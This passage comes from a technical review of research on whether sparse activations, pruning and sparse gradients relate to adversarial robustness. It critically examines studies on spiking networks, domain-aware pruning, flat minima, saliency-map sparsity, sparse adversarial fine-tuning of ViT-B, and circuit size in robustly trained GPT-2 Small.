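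Premise 4 is the main problem. A spiking unit's output is a step, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so both training and attacks have to use a smooth substitute. Luu and Luu found that the gradient's length stayed stable and took this as evidence against gradient masking, but a gradient of normal length can still point in an unhelpful direction. They also concede that masked gradients may have influenced the benchmark results, and they report only FGSM and a seven-step PGD attack.

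An adaptive attack could run the network with max pooling but compute the gradient as if it used average pooling. If accuracy then fell to the level of the network with average pooling, the network with max pooling would not be more robust after all. Until someone runs such a test with more steps and other substitutes for the spike, the seven-point difference is weak evidence that sparse gradients protect a network.

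### Networks with few weights

Pruning can also appear to make a network more robust. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) introduces DAP, a method that removes weights to help a classifier cope with unfamiliar kinds of images. For each weight, DAP compares the loss gradients on several kinds of training image. It tends to keep the weight if the gradients all have the same sign and remove it if the signs conflict. The remaining weights keep their original values.

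This is weight sparsity, and removing weights doesn't necessarily make activations sparser. When the three-unit network's input is (1, 0.5), $h_2$ is inactive because its total is −1 + 0.25 = −0.75. Deleting its connection from $x_1$ leaves a total of 0.25, so $h_2$ switches on and all three units are active. Sazdar and colleagues don't report how many units are active in their pruned networks.

The table compares the accuracy of a full ResNet-50 under PGD attacks with that of a version with 80% of its weights removed, on kinds of images that the networks had not seen in training. PACS contains images in different styles, such as cartoons, and OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects.

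| Largest change per pixel | PACS, full network | PACS, 80% of weights removed | OfficeHome, full network | OfficeHome, 80% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 levels of 255 | 61.7% | 75.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% |
| 2 levels | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 8 levels | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The pruned network is clearly more accurate under small and medium changes. At 8 levels, the limit in most of the CIFAR-10 tests above, both networks fail almost completely. Pruning may have moved the adversarial examples somewhat further from the original inputs, but it did not remove them.

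Sazdar and colleagues used non-adaptive attacks, FGSM and PGD with five or ten steps. They interpret the widening gap at medium attack strength as a sign that the pruned network is intrinsically more resistant, but the gap would also widen if the pruned network's gradients were less useful to a short attack. Such gradient masking is less obvious here than with k-winners-take-all, since removing weights adds neither jumps nor randomness. Still, better tests would be a longer attack with several random starting points, or adversarial images made on the full network and then tried on the pruned one.

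It is also unclear whether robustness depends on how many weights are removed or only on which ones. Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights with conflicting gradients may also create the directions that attacks exploit, although they note that the two properties are distinct. The adversarial tests include no other pruning method, and at 80% pruning, the usual method of removing the smallest weights had already reduced accuracy on unaltered PACS images to 46.9%. Comparing the methods at 40% pruning, where the usual one still reached 84.3%, could separate the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of which weights are removed.

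## Whether robust training makes the computation sparser

Training a network to resist attacks could make its computation sparser, even if sparse activation does not protect a network. Researchers have studied this in active units, input gradients, weight gradients, and features and circuits. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

### Flat minima and active units

One theoretical link between robustness and the number of active units comes from research on ordinary training. Li and colleagues found that transformers end up with few active units even though they aren't explicitly trained to. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised it in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*.

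A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. It is flat if small changes hardly raise the loss. Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, and the resulting noise tends to push the weights out of sharp minima and into flat ones.

For a layer of ReLU units, the 2026 version of the theory states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of active units}\big] = \frac{F}{\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x\rVert^2 \Big(\dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j}\Big)^2 \,\Big|\, a_j > 0\Big]}$$

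Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The average in the denominator covers active units only. $F$ measures flatness with respect to the layer's incoming weights, and a lower value means a flatter minimum. Dividing both sides by the number of units in the layer gives the share of units that are active.

$F$ is the sum of the curvature of the loss along each of these weights, plus a similar term for the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, as is usual in classification, $F$ equals the average squared length of the loss gradient on a single example. Only active units contribute to this squared length, and each active unit $j$ adds $\lVert x\rVert^2(\partial \ell/\partial a_j)^2$.

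In the three-unit network at (1, 0.5), the squared length of the input is 1.25. If we use the slope of $y$ in place of the loss gradient, $h_1$ adds 1.25 × 3² = 11.25, $h_3$ adds 1.25 × 0.2² = 0.05, and the inactive $h_2$ adds nothing. The total is 11.3 and the average per active unit is 5.65, so their ratio is 2, the number of active units.

The formula is therefore a total divided by an average. It holds exactly for both dense and sparse networks, before and after training, so it can't by itself explain why training silences units. The explanation has to come from how the total and the average change.

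Peng and colleagues measured both while training an image transformer with ReLU. $F$ rose during training, especially at the beginning, but the denominator rose faster, so the ratio fell. The network became sparser because the loss grew more sensitive to the units that were still active. By this measure, the network did not become flatter. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of why the two quantities change this way.

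Late in training on ImageNet, the share of active units rose again. Peng and colleagues suspect that the scale factors in the normalisation step before each layer had shrunk, which would reduce $\lVert x\rVert^2$, so they kept these factors at 1 or above. They also gave each token its own trainable bias, to increase the noise, and replaced ReLU with a function whose slope increases with the unit's total. Together these changes lowered the active share on test images from 8.7% to 5.5%, and accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.8%. In an earlier run without the limit on the scale factors, the improvement was much smaller. The formula is thus a useful guide to making activations sparser, although the team trained each model only once.

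### What flatness has to do with robustness

$F$ also reflects how much small random changes to the weights raise the loss on average. In a transformer, all tokens share the same weights and their gradients can partly cancel, so the formula applies to an imaginary copy of the network in which every token has its own weights. Randomly changing these separate weights is like adding independent noise to each token's hidden features, so a low $F$ indicates robustness to random noise inside the network.

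The 2023 version calls this "implicit adversarial robustness", but it is not robustness in the worst-case sense, because no attacker chooses the noise in this calculation and the noise does not enter at the input.

In 2023, Peng and colleagues connected flatness to sparsity through a chain of upper bounds. Under these bounds, a network could also become flatter in other ways, such as by shrinking certain weights, so they needed further arguments about the weight matrices to rule these out. The 2026 version, whose title no longer mentions adversarial robustness, replaces the bounds with an equality and keeps the competing factors in the denominator, where they can be measured.

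The revision puts more emphasis on derivative sparsity. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues used activation functions that output a non-zero constant over a wide range of input totals. In most layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero while at least 70% of the activations were non-zero. Training moved units onto the flat part of the function even though their output there was non-zero. The theory therefore predicts zero slopes, and predicts silent units only for functions such as ReLU, whose slope is zero where the output is zero.

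Peng and colleagues cite two earlier results that are closer to the reverse claim. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that activations became sparser when training minimised the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. Bricken and colleagues found the same when they added random noise to the training inputs. Training for some kinds of robustness can thus make units inactive. Neither method trains on adversarial inputs, though, and the formula does not predict the effect of adversarial training, which could change both the numerator and the denominator.

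### Sparse gradients at the input

Adversarial training has a better-documented effect on the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Maps of this gradient tend to look noisy for ordinary image classifiers and cleaner for adversarially trained ones. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) try to explain why in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

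The three-unit network illustrates the basic reason. Its gradient at (1, 0.5) is (6.2, −2.8), which has length 6.80. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can lower the output by 0.1 × (6.2 + 2.8) = 0.90. If the gradient were (6.8, 0), which has the same length, the attacker could lower the output by only 0.68. Training against such attacks therefore favours gradients whose absolute slopes have a small sum, and penalties on such sums are known to push many entries to zero. If the attacker can instead move the input a total distance of 0.1, the output falls by 0.68 in both cases, so the sparse gradient has no advantage.

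Lunk and colleagues prove a more general result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. Their training objective has three parts: the ordinary error, a penalty for how far a permitted change can push the output in the wrong direction, and a penalty on large weights. They let the number of examples and hidden units grow without limit, while the permitted change $\epsilon$ and the weight penalty $\lambda$ shrink to zero at matching rates. A subsequence of the solutions then converges to a function $f$ with the lowest possible error. Among all functions with that error, $f$ minimises

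$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the sum of the absolute slopes, averaged over the data. The second term reflects how large the weights must be to represent $f$. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$.

This explains less than it seems to. The objective matches that of adversarial training only for particular loss functions, although the two gave similar results in the team's experiments. More importantly, the penalty can affect which function is reached in the limit only if several functions share the lowest error. With the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments, the theorem's assumptions allow just one such function, because that loss is strictly convex and the data can fall anywhere in the input space, so the penalty has no effect in the limit.

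The penalty still matters when $\epsilon$ is fixed, as it is in practice, because training can then make the slopes smaller even if this slightly increases the error. This simpler argument probably explains real networks better.

The experiments are more persuasive. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with various limits on the change per pixel, five times per limit, and also examined ResNet-50 models that another group had trained on ImageNet. As the limit increased, the sum of absolute slopes decreased and more slopes fell below fixed thresholds. Even small limits had this effect, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

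Counting slopes below a threshold is not enough to show sparsity, because halving every slope would also raise the count. The Hoyer index, which does not depend on the gradient's overall size, rose too. It did not rise with stronger weight decay or when training used attacks limited by total distance, so the effect appears to be specific to training against changes bounded per pixel, as the basic argument predicts.

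Sparse input gradients do not imply sparse activations, or the reverse. If two active units have input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the output is their sum, the gradient is (2, 0), so half its entries are zero although every unit is active. If instead only one of 100 units is active, with input weights (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), which has no zeros.

### Where the adversarial gradient falls among the weights

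Adversarial training uses the loss gradient to determine how much to adjust each weight. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured how this gradient was distributed across the parameters of a pretrained ViT-B as they adapted it to CIFAR-10. They summed the absolute gradient at each parameter over training. The top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total, and the bottom half for almost none.

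They then tested whether training only those parameters would be enough. They ran one round of adversarial training on the full training set and ranked the weights in the attention and feed-forward blocks by their accumulated gradient. They then restarted from the original model and updated only the top 5%, which came to 3.1 million of the model's 85.2 million parameters, or 3.6%.

| Weights that training could change | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, 20-step PGD |
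|---|---|---|
| All | 85.0% | 43.6% |
| Top 5% by adversarial gradient | 82.6% | 44.4% |
| Top 1% by adversarial gradient | 81.5% | 43.7% |
| Top 5% by gradient on unaltered images | 54.3% | 25.4% |
| Random 5% | 52.3% | 11.9% |

Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, training only the top 5% of weights gave 41.6% accuracy, and full training gave 41.2%. In two other image transformers, training the top 5% scored two to three percentage points lower than full training on the same test. Training a small part of the weights is therefore enough to learn nearly all of the robustness, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

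The choice of weights clearly matters, but one comparison is puzzling. The selections based on adversarial and unaltered images share 31% of their weights, or about 1.5% of the candidates, yet the top 1% by adversarial gradient were enough on their own. Either few of the shared weights are in that top 1%, or training the remaining ones did harm.

Wang and colleagues call the selected weights critical for robustness. Setting the top 5% to zero in a fully trained robust model cut accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.5%. But zeroing the top 5% also cut accuracy on unaltered images, from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights matter to the network in general. When the researchers recomputed the selection during training, it overlapped 96% with the original after one pass through the data and 56% after ten.

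The 67.7% figure does not show that adversarial training concentrates the gradient, because the gradient in ordinary training may be just as concentrated. Sun and colleagues had trained networks in the ordinary way using only 1% to 4% of the gradient entries at each layer. The change that robust training needs to make is sparse, but the resulting network is no sparser, because the frozen weights are still used in every prediction.

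### Two versions of GPT-2 Small

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is the most direct test of whether robust training simplifies a network's computation. It compares language models that differ only in whether their further training included attacks.

All the models started from the published GPT-2 Small and read the same billion tokens in the same order. One continued with ordinary training. Six others minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

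$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The attack alters the vectors that represent the tokens in ten PGD steps. It can move each vector by at most 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average vector length, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.5, giving six combinations. The altered vectors need not correspond to any real words, so resistance to this attack doesn't imply resistance to misleading text.

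The task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. All seven models preferred the right name at least 99.4% of the time, so skill does not explain any difference in their circuits. To check for gradient masking, Elimadi required that the ten-step attack raise the loss by at most 0.10 more than a one-step attack. Four of the six robust models passed. The check is limited because the models had trained on that ten-step attack. The main comparison uses the most robust of the four. The attack raised its loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary model.

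### Fewer features across prompts

Elimadi trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on the internal vectors entering the eighth block. Both autoencoders had 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model's autoencoder.

Across 1,000 name prompts and their corrupted versions, 1,612 autoencoder features (not network units) were active at least once at the relevant words in the ordinary model, and 1,196 in the robust one. The gap was similar for autoencoders with other random starting weights. Both autoencoders were trained to use the same average number of features per token, so the lower total probably means that the robust model used the same features on more of the prompts. The two models would then differ in how much their active features overlap between prompts, like the layers with fixed and changing active sets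 discussed earlier, rather than in how many features are active at once.

Contributions were no more concentrated among the active features in the robust model than in the ordinary one. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the absolute contributions, compared with 343 in the ordinary model, but these were 23% and 21% of each model's active features.

### Smaller circuits at high faithfulness

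Elimadi next used a version of attribution patching to rank all 32,491 edges between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, then measured faithfulness when keeping only the top 512, 1,000, 2,000 or more edges. The table gives the smallest number of edges tested that reached each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, ordinary model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
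| Edges, robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model needs fewer edges than the robust model to reach 70% faithfulness, but the robust model needs a quarter as many at 90% and an eighth as many at 95%. Elimadi concludes that simpler features do not reliably mean smaller circuits, but that robust models have much smaller circuits when high faithfulness is required.

The underlying faithfulness values make the second conclusion look less dramatic:

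| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust model | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 edges, the two models differ in faithfulness by only four percentage points. The ordinary model's faithfulness then barely changes up to 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness becomes a large difference in the number of edges needed to reach a given level. At 2,000 edges, the ordinary model is about one point short of 90%. The robust model passes 95% at 2,000 edges but falls to 92% at 4,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 95% as the circuit grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary one 16,000, a factor of two instead of eight.

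Elimadi does not count subgraphs with less than 85% faithfulness as circuits. The area under the whole faithfulness curve, which includes those subgraphs, is higher for the ordinary model (0.87) than for the robustly trained one (0.60).

The robust models' advantage at high faithfulness did recur. All six needed at most 2,000 edges for both 90% and 95%. Elimadi also trained a second pair of models, one robust and one ordinary, on a different collection of text. For 90%, the robust model needed 1,000 edges and the ordinary one 4,000. For 95%, they needed 2,000 and 8,000. However, the six robust models were all compared with the same ordinary model, so the pattern rests on only two ordinary training runs. The ordinary model's advantage at 70% did not recur in the second pair, where the ordinary model needed 1,000 edges and the robust model 512.

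The evidence comes from one small model and one task on which the two versions performed equally well. On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust model also needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness (2,000 against 8,000). But its score on that task had dropped from 0.67 to 0.44, so the smaller circuit may just reflect weaker ability.

### Features that share dimensions

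A robust model might use fewer features because it stops representing some of them. In what researchers call superposition, a layer with 20 dimensions represents more than 20 features by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as few of them occur at the same time. The overlap causes interference, because one feature can partly activate another. Gorton and Lewis reported in 2025 that adversarial examples exploit this interference and that adversarial training reduces superposition.

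Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looks for the cause in very small models that compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

A feature counts as dropped if its column in $W$ has a length close to zero. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models did. In a second experiment, the data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them.

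Elimadi equates the weak features with the "non-robust features" of earlier work, patterns that help a classifier on ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. On this account, adversarial training discards them, leaving fewer features to fit into the same space.

The experiment's design makes this outcome very likely. An attack can be up to a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 with these amplitudes, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Attacks can therefore be several times larger than any weak feature, so a model gains little by representing one. The models also learn to reconstruct their inputs without labels, so the experiment can't test whether the dropped features would have helped with classification. Elimadi chose the four settings from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features. When inputs were less sparse, both kinds of model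 dropped most features, and when inputs were much sparser, both kept them all.

The fall from 1,612 to 1,196 features in GPT-2 Small fits this account, but it doesn't show that the robust model represents fewer features in total. Both autoencoders had the same number of features by design, and at most one feature in each went unused. The GPT-2 preprint also cites work by Bereska and colleagues in which adversarial training could increase the number of features.

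### Whether these are one phenomenon

Some of these forms of sparsity have a common mathematical ingredient. Let $\delta$ be the loss gradient at the totals inside a layer's units, which is zero for every silent ReLU unit. With $W$ as the layer's incoming weights and $x$ as its input,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = W^\top \delta$$

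If few units are active, $\delta$ has few non-zero entries, and so does the weight gradient for that example. The input gradient also depends on $\delta$, but multiplying by $W^\top$ spreads each remaining entry over all the inputs connected to that unit. At (1, 0.5) in the three-unit network, $h_2$ is inactive, so two of the six weight gradients are zero, but both input gradients are non-zero. Activation sparsity therefore carries over more directly to the weight gradient than to the input gradient.

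The experiments also suggest that sparser input gradients and fewer features have separate causes. Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients in image classifiers when the training attacks were limited per pixel, but not when they were limited by distance. Both of Elimadi's studies used distance-limited attacks and still found fewer features. The models and data also differed, so these results cast doubt on a shared cause but don't rule it out.

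In GPT-2 Small, too, different measures of sparsity give different results. The robust model used about a quarter fewer features than the ordinary model on the name prompts, but its circuit had as many edges at 85% faithfulness. In ViT-B, the adversarial gradient was concentrated in a few weights, but this did not make the trained network sparse.

The evidence on whether robust training makes activations sparser is indirect, because the flatness account describes ordinary training and the adversarial training experiments described here measured other quantities. A direct test would be to train a ReLU network twice from the same starting weights, once with attacks and once without, and count the active units on the same unaltered inputs. Measuring input gradients and circuit sizes in the same pair of networks, with both kinds of attack limit, would show which of these forms of sparsity change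 together.
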